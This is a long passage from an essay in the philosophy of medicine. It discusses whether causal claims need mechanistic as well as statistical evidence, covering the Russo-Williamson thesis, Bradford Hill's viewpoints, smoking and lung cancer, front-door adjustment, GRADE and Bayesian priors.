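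EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) reports that several large epidemiological studies linked semaglutide with roughly double the risk of NAION in adults with type 2 diabetes, or about one extra case for every 10,000 people who take the drug for a year. In clinical trials, the risk also appeared slightly higher than on placebo. The committee considered laboratory and animal data too, but its announcement does not propose a mechanism. The Pharmaceutical Journal explains that NAION results from reduced blood flow to the optic nerve. This is the last part of a possible mechanism, but it does not explain how semaglutide would reduce the flow.

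A harm this rare is difficult to study in a trial. If the risk rises from one case to two per 10,000 people a year, researchers would need to follow about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They therefore have to rely heavily on observational studies, where confounding could plausibly account for a doubling of risk. For example, people who take semaglutide may have more severe diabetes than people who take other drugs. The trial data make this explanation less likely, but they include few cases.

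The EMA classes the side effect as "very rare", meaning it may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people who take the drug. That figure can mislead someone who expects to take the drug for many years. If the extra risk stayed constant, ten years of treatment would produce about one additional case for every 1,000 people.

On the EBM+ scale, a reviewer might call the causal claim only arguable or provisionally established, depending on how strongly the trials supported the existence of a mechanism. EMA's conclusion sounds firmer. It advises patients who suddenly lose vision to contact a doctor without delay, and those with confirmed NAION to stop taking the drug. This advice would be sensible on either rating, because the possible harm is serious and a warning does little harm compared with waiting for someone to find the mechanism.

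## Weaker versions of the thesis, and whether the two kinds are distinct

Psychiatrists established that lithium works without knowing how, so the Russo-Williamson thesis can be true only if it requires very little knowledge of the mechanism. Some philosophers have responded by proposing explicitly weaker versions. Others doubt that mechanistic evidence is a separate kind of evidence, since researchers usually discover mechanisms by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes.

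### Three ambiguities in the thesis

Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, argued that people who ask for mechanistic evidence may want quite different things.

Evidence can be classified as statistical or mechanistic by how researchers obtained it or by what it is evidence of. Defenders of the thesis have since adopted the second definition, under which a randomised trial can provide mechanistic evidence, as one could for the drug encainide.

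They may also have different mechanisms in mind. Fiorentino and Dammann, in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, give the example of an antidepressant that makes a patient happier. It may do this partly by changing how nerve cells take up serotonin and partly by changing how the patient's family get on. Someone who asks for evidence of "the mechanism" might mean either or both of these, and might also want to know about any effects of the drug that make the patient less happy.

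Finally, they may disagree about how much evidence of a mechanism is enough, from some reason to think that one exists to the much stricter requirement of good evidence for every step of the mechanism.

Illari supports two of the weaker versions of the thesis and rejects the stronger ones. She also points out that researchers often use the same methods to gather both kinds of evidence. A rule requiring one clinical trial and one laboratory study would therefore not guarantee evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, because both studies might support only the correlation or only the mechanism.

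Her distinctions explain why the two sides are often arguing about different versions of the thesis. Howick and Broadbent mostly attack demanding versions, while Williamson defends an undemanding one that critics call trivial. The weaker theses below are attempts to find a version in between.

### Gillies: a plausible mechanism is enough

Donald Gillies proposes that researchers must establish the correlation, but that the mechanism need only be plausible, meaning that general background knowledge supports it even if nobody has tested it experimentally.

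Gillies's main example is smoking. In 1976 Richard Doll and Richard Peto reported on twenty years of observations of male British doctors, and Gillies thinks they were justified in claiming to have established that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody had confirmed the mechanism by then, but scientists knew that cigarette smoke contains many chemicals, that some of these probably reach a regular smoker's lungs, and that certain chemicals can start tumours.

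One objection is that people can nearly always think of a plausible mechanism, as Daniel Steel has argued about the social sciences. Gillies's definition is stricter than this objection assumes, because it requires background knowledge to support the mechanism. But that knowledge can be very general. If it is enough to know that swallowed chemicals sometimes affect the mind, almost any psychiatric drug will have a plausible mechanism.

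In practice, then, Gillies's requirement would mainly exclude effects that conflict with established science, such as healing by prayers said years later. Excluding them is useful, but Broadbent already accepts that a causal claim with no remotely plausible mechanism is tentative, so he and Gillies disagree less than their positions on the Russo-Williamson thesis suggest.

### The view that either kind can be enough

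A more radical proposal replaces "and" with "or", so researchers need evidence of a correlation or of a mechanism, but not necessarily both. Someone who holds this view can still think that mechanisms are important for understanding a causal claim, even when they aren't needed to establish it. A doctor who has read only the trials of a drug can know that it works and predict that it will help patients, but she needs the mechanism to explain why it helps them.

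The requirement for statistical evidence is easier to defend than the requirement for mechanistic evidence. Good trials measure a drug's overall effect, but knowing one mechanism isn't enough to tell whether other mechanisms mask its effect.

Claveau (2012), in *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences*, nevertheless found a case where mechanistic evidence seemed to be enough. He analysed three causal claims from research on how a country's institutions affect its unemployment rate. The researchers drew extensively on both kinds of evidence, but he judged that they had established one of the claims with mechanistic evidence alone.

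A defender of the thesis can reply by classifying evidence by what it supports. Suppose economists know that a new tax makes hiring more expensive, that employers respond by hiring fewer people, and that nothing else about the tax creates jobs. They can conclude that unemployment will be higher with the tax than without it. They have established both a mechanism and a difference in outcomes, without comparing countries that have the tax with countries that don't. Shan and Williamson make a similar point about parachutes.

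This reply is reasonable, but it brings the thesis close to the "or" view. Williamson already allows that very good comparative studies can establish a mechanism. If very good mechanistic studies can also establish a correlation, then either kind of study can sometimes be enough. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often this happens. In the tax example, the economists had to know that nothing else about the tax creates jobs, and they would rarely know that, since the government might, for instance, spend the revenue on hiring nurses.

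Claveau also gives a simpler explanation of why researchers look for both kinds of evidence. He thinks they are following a common strategy of relying on varied evidence. A detective with a fingerprint and a witness is in a better position than one with two witnesses, but not every conviction needs a fingerprint. On this account, mechanistic evidence is valuable when it is unlikely to share the errors of the comparative studies, and there is no need for a special rule requiring it.

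Maziarz (2023), in *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks medical researchers use at least three concepts of cause. Observational studies support claims about probabilities, laboratory research supports claims about mechanisms, and randomised trials support claims about what happens when someone intervenes. Each kind of claim can justify a different kind of clinical decision, so a doctor does not always need several kinds of evidence.

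One of Maziarz's examples is a study of Israeli conscripts which found that older fathers were more likely to have children with autism. Nobody could ethically run a trial on this question. On his account, the finding can support predictions, such as which children are at higher risk, without showing that men could lower the risk by having children earlier.

That is true, but a prediction may not need a causal claim at all. In the coffee example at the beginning, coffee drinkers were more likely to fall ill, and an insurer could have used this to set premiums even though coffee didn't cause the illness. Evidence that is good enough for prediction may therefore leave open the question Russo and Williamson wanted to answer.

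### Wilde's dilemma

Michael Wilde, who has worked on EBM+, thinks defenders of the thesis must either keep its strong form and deny a convincing counterexample, or weaken it and give up their account of what causal claims explain.

Wilde also uses smoking as his counterexample, but he argues that doctors had established well before 1976 that it causes lung cancer. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians considered whether some common cause might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. It concluded that smoking itself causes the disease, and suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places. Wilde thinks these proposals would have been inappropriate if the causal claim had not been established, because mistaken policies cost money and make the public less likely to trust later advice.

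I don't find this last step very convincing. Lung cancer was usually fatal, and telling people about the risk had little downside, so the College could have justified much of its advice even if it had been only fairly confident. The College's conclusion after considering the main rival explanation is better evidence.

Wilde also denies that the epidemiological studies had established a mechanism by themselves. They provided very little detail about it, so he thinks they made it plausible at most. Williamson could answer that his version of the thesis requires only the existence of some mechanism, not its details.

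The other side of the dilemma starts from one of Russo and Williamson's original arguments, that causal claims in medicine are supposed to explain things. Wilde sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A causal claim explains an effect by pointing to a mechanism that really exists.
2. So if smoking causes lung cancer, it follows logically that a mechanism links them.
3. Anyone who has established a claim has also established whatever follows logically from it.
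4. So nobody has established that smoking causes lung cancer without also establishing that a mechanism links them.

Gillies says the mechanism need only be plausible, so he denies the conclusion and must reject one of the earlier steps. Wilde treats the third step as part of what "establish" means here, which leaves Gillies to reject the idea that causal claims imply mechanisms. But if a causal claim can be true and explanatory without any mechanism, it is hard to see why researchers should have to find even a plausible one.

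Wilde's solution is to apply the two views at different stages. Before researchers establish a causal claim, they need an established correlation and a plausible mechanism, as Gillies says. Once they have established the claim, they have also established that a mechanism exists, as Russo and Williamson say.

Researchers can reach a stronger conclusion about the mechanism without doing another study. This may seem odd, but Wilde compares it to ordinary knowledge. Someone who has seen many green emeralds may come to know that all emeralds are green, although the ones she has seen don't guarantee it. She can then use that knowledge to conclude that the next emerald will be green.

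This proposal is coherent, but there is also a more direct reason why the dilemma is not so serious. Doctors who accept that causes need mechanisms should be at least as confident that a mechanism links smoking to cancer as they are that smoking causes cancer. So when Gillies calls the mechanism "merely plausible", he must mean how much support it had apart from the correlation, not how confident doctors should be after seeing all the evidence. On this reading, his thesis is that researchers need some independent support for a mechanism but don't have to establish it independently, which is compatible with all four steps of the argument.

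Only Gillies's half of Wilde's proposal gives practical advice to someone reviewing a drug. The Russo-Williamson half describes only what follows once the reviewer has reached a verdict.

### Whether mechanistic evidence is a separate kind

All these versions assume that people can tell the two kinds of evidence apart, which is harder than it looks because papers about mechanisms contain many comparisons.

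Fiorentino and Dammann looked at a 2014 paper in *Cell* in which researchers reported a new hormone, meteorin-like, and concluded that it increases the body's energy use. The paper's figures had 50 parts, 44 of which were graphs showing a correlation between two variables. In one experiment, for example, mice made to produce the hormone tended to have higher levels of interleukin-4 and interleukin-13, two molecules involved in inflammation.

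Like encainide's effect on extra heartbeats, this result can be either kind of evidence. It is difference-making evidence about interleukin levels. It is also mechanistic evidence about energy use, because the interleukins are a supposed step in the mechanism that affects energy use.

In *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it*, Marchionni and Reijula (2018) argue from cases like this that mechanistic evidence is difference-making evidence about the parts of the path between a cause and its effect.

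They illustrate this with the "broken windows" theory, which holds that visible signs of petty crime encourage serious crime because they suggest to potential offenders that nobody will punish them. Researchers could test a policy by having the police crack down on petty crime in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, or test the mechanism by randomly varying the visible signs themselves. Both would be randomised experiments that compare outcomes, and they would differ only in which link they test.

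Marchionni and Reijula reject four other ways of drawing the distinction:

| Supposed difference | Why they reject it |
|---|---|
| Statistical and mechanistic evidence come from different methods | One laboratory experiment can show both that people stick with a default option and why they do |
| Statistical evidence is numerical, and mechanistic evidence is descriptive | Researchers often work out mechanisms from patterns of correlation |
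| Statistical evidence is about populations, and mechanistic evidence is about individuals | Finding out how common a mechanism is takes statistics about a population |
| Statistical evidence is about large-scale things, and mechanistic evidence is about smaller ones | Mechanisms need not operate at a lower level than the effects they explain |

The last row is a reason to be careful with the common description of mechanistic evidence as difference-making evidence "at a lower level". In the antidepressant example, the mechanism includes the patient's family, which is a larger unit than the patient. It is safer to say that mechanistic evidence concerns the steps between cause and effect.

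One objection is that comparisons never show how a cause produces its effect. Marchionni and Reijula discuss the political scientist David Waldner, who points out that to explain why pressing a car's accelerator makes it go faster, we describe combustion and torque rather than list more variables between the pedal and the speed. They reply that researchers in medicine and social policy can rarely observe such a continuous process and have to infer it from correlations.

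"Rarely" seems right, but there are exceptions. Fiorentino and Dammann describe a microscope video of an immune cell moving towards a yeast cell and swallowing it. Viewers can see what happened without a control group. They also count evidence about structure, such as Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA, which helped James Watson and Francis Crick propose how DNA copies itself. But Fiorentino and Dammann think direct observation like the video is uncommon in the health sciences, and that structure alone is seldom enough. Watson and Crick called their proposal speculative in 1953.

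So most mechanistic evidence in medicine consists of comparisons, but not all of it does.

### The reply that the claim matters

Defenders of the thesis can accept nearly all of this. If evidence is classified by what it supports, the thesis requires researchers to establish two things, but they can use comparisons for both. Marchionni and Reijula mention that Stefan Dragulinescu even thinks the importance of difference-making within mechanisms supports the thesis.

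The two kinds of evidence remain distinct because evidence for every step in a mechanism can still fail to show an overall effect. Suppose a drug raises the level of some hormone, but only in women, and the hormone lowers blood pressure, but only in men. Trials in both sexes would find that the drug raises hormone levels on average and that the hormone lowers blood pressure on average. Both results would be correct, but the drug would not lower anyone's blood pressure. Researchers would discover this only if they compared the blood pressure of people who took the drug with that of people who didn't, or looked at the sexes separately.

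The overlap weakens the comparison with reinforced concrete, in which each kind of evidence makes up for the other's weaknesses. Fiorentino and Dammann mostly accept that idea, but point out that if the evidence for each step is itself a correlation, then confounding, bias or chance could explain that correlation too.

How much the two kinds of evidence help each other depends on where they came from. If researchers test the steps in a mechanism through randomised experiments on mice, a confounder that affects human volunteers can't affect the mice, although the mice may respond differently from people. If they test the steps by observing the same people as in the original comparison, poverty or smoking could distort both sets of results. *EnviroGenomarkers* gives a more favourable picture of a project of the same name, where scientists constantly moved back and forth between the two kinds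 of evidence. It argues that reviewers should treat both kinds equally. Moving back and forth is good practice, but it protects less against confounding if both kinds come from the same people.

Jones and colleagues criticise hierarchies of evidence by pointing out that some trials are mechanistic studies. Marchionni and Reijula use a similar point to defend hierarchies, arguing that one that ranks methods doesn't necessarily rank mechanistic evidence low. They are right, but in practice a reviewer who uses a hierarchy to decide which studies to read will probably leave out most laboratory experiments, and many of the studies that examine a mechanism's steps are laboratory experiments.

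### A mechanism as statistical data

A measured step in a mechanism can sometimes correct for a confounder that nobody has measured. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how, and called the method front-door adjustment. He illustrates it with smoking. Suppose that smoking may cause a lung disease by leaving tar in the lungs, but that an unknown gene may also make people more likely both to smoke and to get the disease. Researchers examine 2,000 people, half of them smokers, and find the following (the figures are invented):

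| Group | People | Cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Smokers without tar | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Non-smokers without tar | 900 | 45 | 5% |

Altogether, 285 of the 1,000 smokers have the disease (28.5%), compared with 65 of the 1,000 non-smokers (6.5%). The difference is 22 percentage points, but some of it may be due to the gene.

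The front-door formula estimates how much of the difference smoking causes:

P(y|do(x)) = Σm P(m|x) Σx' P(y|m,x')P(x')

Here x is whether someone smokes, m is whether they have tar in their lungs, and y is whether they have the disease. The expression do(x) means setting x for the whole population, for example by making everyone smoke, instead of observing who does. The formula uses x', which also stands for smoking or not smoking, to average over both groups.

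The inner sum gives the risk that tar would produce in the whole population. Half the population smokes, so if everyone had tar, the risk would be the average of 30% and 20%, or 25%. If no one had tar, it would be the average of 15% and 5%, or 10%.

The outer sum weights the risks with and without tar by how often smoking leads to tar. If everyone smoked, 90% would have tar and 10% would not, so the risk would be 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 10% = 23.5%. If no one smoked, it would be 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 10% = 11.5%. Smoking therefore raises the risk by 12 percentage points, and the gene accounts for the other 10.

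Researchers can get this answer without a trial and without knowing what the gene is. But they have to assume several things:

- Smoking affects the disease only by leaving tar in the lungs.
- Nothing unmeasured influences both smoking and tar.
- Nothing unmeasured influences both tar and the disease, except by way of smoking.
- Some smokers have no tar, some non-smokers have it, and the researchers can measure both smoking and tar accurately.

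On these assumptions, the gene is equally common among smokers with and without tar, so comparing those two groups shows the effect of tar alone. The same is true of non-smokers. The drug that raises a hormone only in women would break the third assumption, because sex would influence both the hormone level and blood pressure.

Every number in the calculation is a frequency, as Marchionni and Reijula would expect, but the frequencies don't justify the assumptions. Among people with tar and among people without it, smokers are 10 percentage points more likely to be ill than non-smokers. The calculation attributes this difference to the gene because it assumes that smoking causes the disease only through tar. If there were no such gene and another chemical in the smoke were responsible for those 10 points, the table would be the same, but smoking would raise the risk by 22 points. If the gene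 and the other chemical were responsible for 5 points each, it would raise the risk by 17.

A randomised trial would give the right answer in all three cases without anyone measuring tar, but nobody could ethically run one. Researchers who rely on the table have to find out from other studies whether tar is the only route. They could, for example, test whether animals exposed to smoke with the tar filtered out develop the disease more often than animals breathing clean air.

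## Plausibility and coherence among Bradford Hill's viewpoints

Epidemiologists were arguing about how much biology a causal claim needs long before Russo and Williamson. The text they cite most often is by Austin Bradford Hill, an English statistician who helped to link smoking with lung cancer. Hill (1965), in *The environment and disease*, asked what doctors should consider before concluding that an association between people's surroundings and an illness is causal. He assumed that the association was clear and that chance was an unlikely explanation, and he offered nine "viewpoints":

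1. Strength: the illness is many times more common among exposed people.
2. Consistency: different researchers find the association in different places and by different methods.
3. Specificity: the exposure goes with particular illnesses in particular people, and not with others.
4. Temporality: the exposure comes before the illness.
5. Biological gradient: people with more exposure have more of the illness.
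6. Plausibility: biologists know of some way the exposure could cause the illness.
7. Coherence: a causal interpretation does not seriously conflict with known facts about the disease.
8. Experiment: the illness becomes rarer when someone reduces the exposure.
9. Analogy: doctors already know that a similar exposure causes a similar illness.

Hill rejected hard-and-fast rules, although people usually call his nine viewpoints the Bradford Hill criteria. He wrote that none of them "can be required as a *sine qua non*". He meant them to help answer a single question: "is there any other way of explaining the set of facts before us". He made no exception for temporality, although a recent review, *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, reports that he did. Such an exception would have been reasonable, since causes come before their effects.

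### Support from biology and conflict with biology

Hill thought biological plausibility was helpful but called it "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. He cited a nineteenth-century essayist who, not knowing that body lice spread typhus, thought it ridiculous for a ship's passenger to blame his typhus on the vermin on sick people's bodies.

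Coherence is a weaker condition. A causal interpretation should not "seriously conflict with the generally known facts" about the disease, but those facts need not support it. The difference matters most when biologists have nothing to say either way:

| What biologists know | Plausible? | Coherent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way for the cause to work | Yes | Yes | Smoking and lung cancer in 1964 |
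| Nothing either way | No | Yes | Soot and cancer in chimney sweeps in the eighteenth century |
| Well-established facts against it | No | No | Prayers said years after an illness |

Plausibility supports a causal claim, while a lack of coherence counts against it. Coherence also covers facts about who gets a disease and when. If lung cancer had become rarer as smoking spread, the claim that smoking causes it would have been plausible but incoherent.

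*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* distinguishes plausibility from coherence with two questions. For plausibility, a reviewer asks whether she can imagine a mechanism that would have produced the data if it had operated. For coherence, she assumes that established theory is correct and asks whether the results fit it. This test of plausibility is easier to pass than Hill's, because people can imagine a mechanism for almost anything.

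The distinction is clear in principle, but Hill himself blurred it by listing laboratory evidence supporting the case against smoking under coherence, when it would have fitted better under plausibility. It is also hard to say which beliefs count as known facts. Semmelweis's critics thought his conclusion conflicted with what everybody knew about bad air, so a coherence test could have misled them as badly as a plausibility test. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland's warning that the conflicting knowledge may itself be wrong.

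Later users have often interpreted coherence more strictly than Hill did. *An epidemiological examination of the subluxation construct using Hill's criteria of causation* examined the chiropractic theory that small misalignments of the spine cause disease. It treated coherence as requiring a study that implicated such misalignments, and found none, but a lack of studies does not mean that the theory conflicts with known facts. *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children* defines coherence as also requiring that there be no plausible rival hypotheses, although all nine viewpoints together are meant to help rule those out.

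Some users of Hill's viewpoints also require plausibility. *Protein intake and cardiovascular diseases*, a review for the German Nutrition Society, states in its grading rules that biological plausibility "must be given in any case". The society may have good reasons to be strict, since studies of diet are so prone to confounding, but Hill doesn't support this rule.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Hill reports that by 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General had found the association between smoking and lung cancer in 29 case-control and seven cohort studies.

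Agreement between the case-control and cohort studies was worth more than the same number of studies of one type. Cancer patients in a case-control study may misremember how much they smoked, but people in a cohort study report their smoking before they fall ill. To illustrate the danger of mere repetition, Hill described a study that asks patients who need surgery for an ulcer or a hernia about recent domestic crises. A man whose wife has just left him can put off a hernia operation, but he needs treatment for a perforated ulcer at once. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises however often researchers repeat the study.

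The association was also very large. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at 20 to 30 times the rate. Hill and Richard Doll had followed British doctors and found a steep gradient, shown in the first three columns here:

| Cigarettes a day | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors a year | Ratio to non-smokers | Largest share who could carry Fisher's gene |
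|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 | 3% |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 | 25% |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 | 61% |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 | 100% |

The best-known critic was the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had developed the theory of randomised experiments. He suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Agreement between case-control and cohort studies does not rule this out, because the gene would affect both.

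The last column of the table shows what would have to be true if smoking were harmless and Fisher's gene accounted for all the differences. Even if every heavy smoker carried the gene and nobody without it ever got lung cancer, at most 3% of non-smokers could carry it. The gene would also have to determine fairly precisely how much people smoked. Such a gene is conceivable, but nobody had evidence of one.

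Hill replied that anything so closely tied to smoking "should be easily detectable", and that critics who could not name it were only speculating. This argument works well for a confounder like diet or occupation but is less convincing for a gene, which nobody could have tested for in 1965. Coherence provides a better answer. Smoking and lung cancer had both become much more common within a generation, and a population's genes hardly change in that time, so Fisher's gene could not explain the rise unless something else had also changed.

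Hill was more cautious about coronary thrombosis, a blockage of the heart's arteries, because smokers died of it at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. He thought the evidence for causation was good, but found it much easier to imagine that exercise or diet explained some of the difference. A harmful habit shared by all smokers and half of non-smokers could produce a ratio of two. Evidence of a mechanism therefore probably matters more for heart disease than for lung cancer.

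By 1964, researchers had some mechanistic evidence about lung cancer. They had found abnormal changes in the cells lining smokers' airways, and had isolated substances from cigarette smoke that caused cancer on the skin of laboratory animals. Fisher's gene could have explained the airway changes, since the people who had them had chosen to smoke, but not the animals' tumours, because researchers had decided which animals to expose. However, an animal's skin is very different from a human lung, so neither finding by itself was enough to show that smoking causes lung cancer.

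### Whether the epidemiology was enough

Philosophers disagree about whether establishing that smoking causes lung cancer required the laboratory work as well as the comparisons. Auker-Howlett compares the views of Anya Plutynski and Donald Gillies, who both think nobody established the mechanism until the 1980s.

Plutynski thinks epidemiology was enough to justify warning the public about tobacco, long before anyone had established how it caused cancer. She accepts that mechanistic evidence can help support causal claims, but not that it is always necessary. For her, the important question is whether researchers have enough evidence to justify a particular action.

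Auker-Howlett replies that this confuses acting on a claim with establishing it, and Hill's address supports him. Hill wrote that people judging evidence on scientific grounds should ignore the consequences of their verdict. In practice, he expected them to restrict a morning sickness drug on slight evidence but to want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes. By that standard, a ban on smoking would have needed much stronger evidence than a warning.

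Gillies gives laboratory experiments a larger role. He bases his view that a plausible mechanism is enough on a theory of causality that connects causes with what people can change by acting. He therefore thinks that researchers can confirm a cause only with evidence from interventions, meaning studies in which they change something instead of only observing it. On his account, the experiments showing that certain chemicals cause cancer both made a mechanism plausible and supplied the interventional evidence that the studies of smokers lacked.

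Auker-Howlett and Wilde object that Gillies also defines a mechanism as a chain of causes, and allows that researchers can learn about mechanisms by observation. If so, observational studies of smokers can also provide evidence about what intervening would do. This is a good objection to Gillies, but it helps Plutynski at least as much as it helps the Russo-Williamson thesis, because if observation can provide this evidence, the laboratory experiments may not have been necessary.

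### What each side can claim from Hill

Hill's more explicit passages support the view that comparisons can be enough. He wrote that nobody can demand plausibility and that a lack of laboratory evidence "cannot nullify the epidemiological observations in man". He pointed out that arsenic causes skin cancer in people, although nobody had produced this effect in any other animal.

Hill's best example is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when even one would have been surprising. The group's death rate from other causes was about normal. All the extra deaths were among men who worked on the chemical processes, and men who joined after changes to the refinery in 1923 had no excess of either cancer. Nobody had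 identified the substance responsible, and until shortly before Hill described the case, animal experiments had given no support. He doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept this "wholly statistical evidence" as proof of a serious hazard.

A defender of the Russo-Williamson thesis could reply that the statistics contained a clue about the mechanism, since the lungs and nasal sinuses are both exposed to whatever a worker breathes in. That clue is enough for Williamson's version of the thesis, but not for anyone who wanted the mechanism identified.

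The thesis's defenders can also cite Hill's main question, whether anything other than causation could explain the facts, because their own argument begins there. Hill also thought laboratory evidence could "enormously strengthen" a causal hypothesis. The *Protocol* for a review of comparative and mechanistic evidence about face masks claims that he wanted evidence of how a drug worked, as well as a trial result, before concluding that the drug had caused a benefit. Its example is his trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. Hill did not treat the positive result as establishing that the drug was effective, because the bacteria could become resistant to it.

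This shows that Hill took mechanisms seriously, but not that he always required evidence of one. Resistance was a specific reason to doubt that the benefit would last. A person can let known biology count against a claim, which is close to what Hill later called coherence, without requiring biology to support every claim.

### How later users changed the list

Hill's list became a standard tool. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2005 guidelines on carcinogens recommend it for judging whether an association is causal. Others have adapted it to kinds of evidence Hill didn't have.

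Fedak, Bernal and colleagues (2015) adapted the viewpoints to molecular data in *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century*. Hill looked for consistency among studies of people, but Fedak and colleagues also count agreement between those studies and laboratory work as consistency. For benzene and acute myeloid leukaemia, animal and cell studies identified the harmful substances the body makes from benzene, one of which produced cell changes like those seen early in the disease. Fedak and colleagues think such results reduce the need for more observational studies.

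This approach could count the same evidence several times. One cell experiment might support consistency, plausibility, coherence and experiment, and so look like four separate results. Fedak and colleagues recognise the related danger that researchers may interpret each criterion in whatever way suits their data.

They also write that statistical significance, not the size of an association, is now the accepted measure of strength. That change undoes much of what Hill intended. He thought significance tests were useful as a warning about chance but did nothing more to prove a hypothesis. In the coffee example at the beginning, the false association would be highly significant in a large enough study.

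Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, compared Bradford Hill's viewpoints with newer methods, including causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their main example is whether alcohol makes people more likely to develop active tuberculosis. A researcher might draw an arrow from alcohol to weakened immunity and another from there to the disease, then add overcrowding as a confounder. Shimonovich and colleagues keep plausibility because researchers must state their assumptions about the mechanism to draw the diagram. They find little use for coherence, partly because it is hard to separate from plausibility. Critics can use a diagram to see which step to question, but an arrow is not evidence that the step occurs.

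They also suggest replacing specificity with a more practical test: looking for an association that could not be causal. For example, overcrowding might spread head lice, but drinking alcohol does not cause them. If drinkers have more lice even after researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the result for tuberculosis may be wrong too. Howick's observation about hormone tablets and murder works in the same way.

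GRADE, the system for rating medical evidence, has no separate category for plausibility. Reviewers usually start with high certainty for randomised trials and low certainty for observational studies, and they can raise the rating by two levels for a very large effect. The evidence from the smoking studies of 1964 would therefore rise from low to high certainty without anyone considering a mechanism, provided that reviewers found no serious faults in the studies.

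*Biological plausibility in environmental health systematic reviews* (2022), a paper about GRADE, argues that reviewers mainly turn to plausibility when direct evidence about people is missing or poor, and they have to decide how far animal or laboratory results apply to people. GRADE already covers this under "indirectness", which lowers the rating of studies whose subjects, exposures or outcomes differ from the ones in question. Knowing that a mechanism is the same in rats and people could therefore make a rat study count for more. But indirectness can only lower a rating, so a well-understood mechanism would not raise the rating of an observational study that already concerned the relevant people and disease. This helps to explain why Ratnayake complains that mechanistic analysis is missing from GRADE appraisals.

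Reviewers also disagree about whether GRADE covers coherence. Shimonovich and colleagues report that some of GRADE's developers think it does, again through indirectness. They reply that indirectness concerns whether the studies apply to the claim, whereas coherence concerns whether the claim fits what else is known, including from studies of other questions. They seem to be right, since a direct trial can still have a result that conflicts with well-established science.

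Savitz (2021), in *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*, would keep biology out of the assessment of individual epidemiological studies. He argues that a study is valid if it is free from bias, and that a plausible mechanism cannot make it less biased. He wants biologists to assess the biological evidence separately, as IARC's mechanistic subgroup does, and reviewers to combine the results afterwards.

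Savitz gives the example of research that linked power lines with cancer. Physicists and engineers said that the findings must be wrong because they contradicted established science. Savitz replies that if the association was not causal, the error had to lie in the studies, for example in how researchers chose the participants or measured their exposure. That is true, but established science can still give people good reason to suspect an error before anyone has found it. The strength of that reason depends on the prior probability of the effect, meaning how likely it was before the studies were done.

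## Rejecting or accepting an association because of its mechanism

Bayes' theorem gives an exact rule for combining the prior probability of an effect with the result of a study:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the effect is real before anyone sees the result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the effect is real than if it isn't.

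Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of a significant result if a drug works (the trial's power) and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of a significant result is then 80/5, or 16. If the drug had a 50% chance of working before the trial, a significant result raises that to 94%. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same result raises that to only 1.6%.

Knowledge of mechanisms can affect the prior odds. A reviewer who knows that a drug blocks the right enzyme starts with higher odds than one who thinks the drug could work only if established chemistry were wrong. The two reviewers can read the same trial, agree that the researchers ran it well, and still reach opposite conclusions.

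### When bias is the better explanation

The calculation so far allows for chance but not for bias. Suppose that one study in five is so biased that it gives a positive result whether or not the effect is real. The probability of a positive result is then 84% if the effect is real (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) and 24% if it isn't (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05). The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 3.5. After a positive result, the drug that started with an even chance of working now has only a 78% chance, and the one that started with a 1 in 1,000 chance has about a 0.35% chance.

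A positive result can come about in three ways, and their probabilities depend heavily on the prior:

| How the positive result came about | Prior of 50% | Prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An unbiased study detected a real effect | 59% | 0.3% |
| An unbiased study was misled by chance | 4% | 17% |
| The study was biased | 37% | 83% |

Before the results came in, each study had a 20% chance of being biased. A positive result raises this to 37% for the plausible drug and 83% for the implausible one. Implausibility therefore makes hidden bias a more likely explanation of a positive result, although Savitz is right that it doesn't make the study itself worse.

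If researchers repeat the study and each study's bias is independent of the others', six positive results in a row would make even the 1 in 1,000 effect more likely than not. But if all the studies share the same bias, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 5, and the probability of that effect stays below 0.5% no matter how many studies there are.

The weakness of this method is that nobody can measure the prior. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and experts who disagree about the mechanism will choose different figures. If someone chooses zero, no evidence will change their mind.

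### Prayer and homeopathy

In Leibovici's trial of prayers said years after the patients' illness, the differences in fever and length of stay were statistically significant. A reader who starts with a one in a million probability that prayer can change the past, and applies the likelihood ratio of 16, should raise that probability to about one in 60,000.

Bias in patients' care cannot explain the result, because their treatment had ended before anyone assigned them to a group. Chance is a better explanation, and the choice of outcomes may have contributed. Leibovici seems to have wanted readers to see the problem. He later wrote that if an effect is improbable enough beforehand, a trial won't make it probable and nobody should run one.

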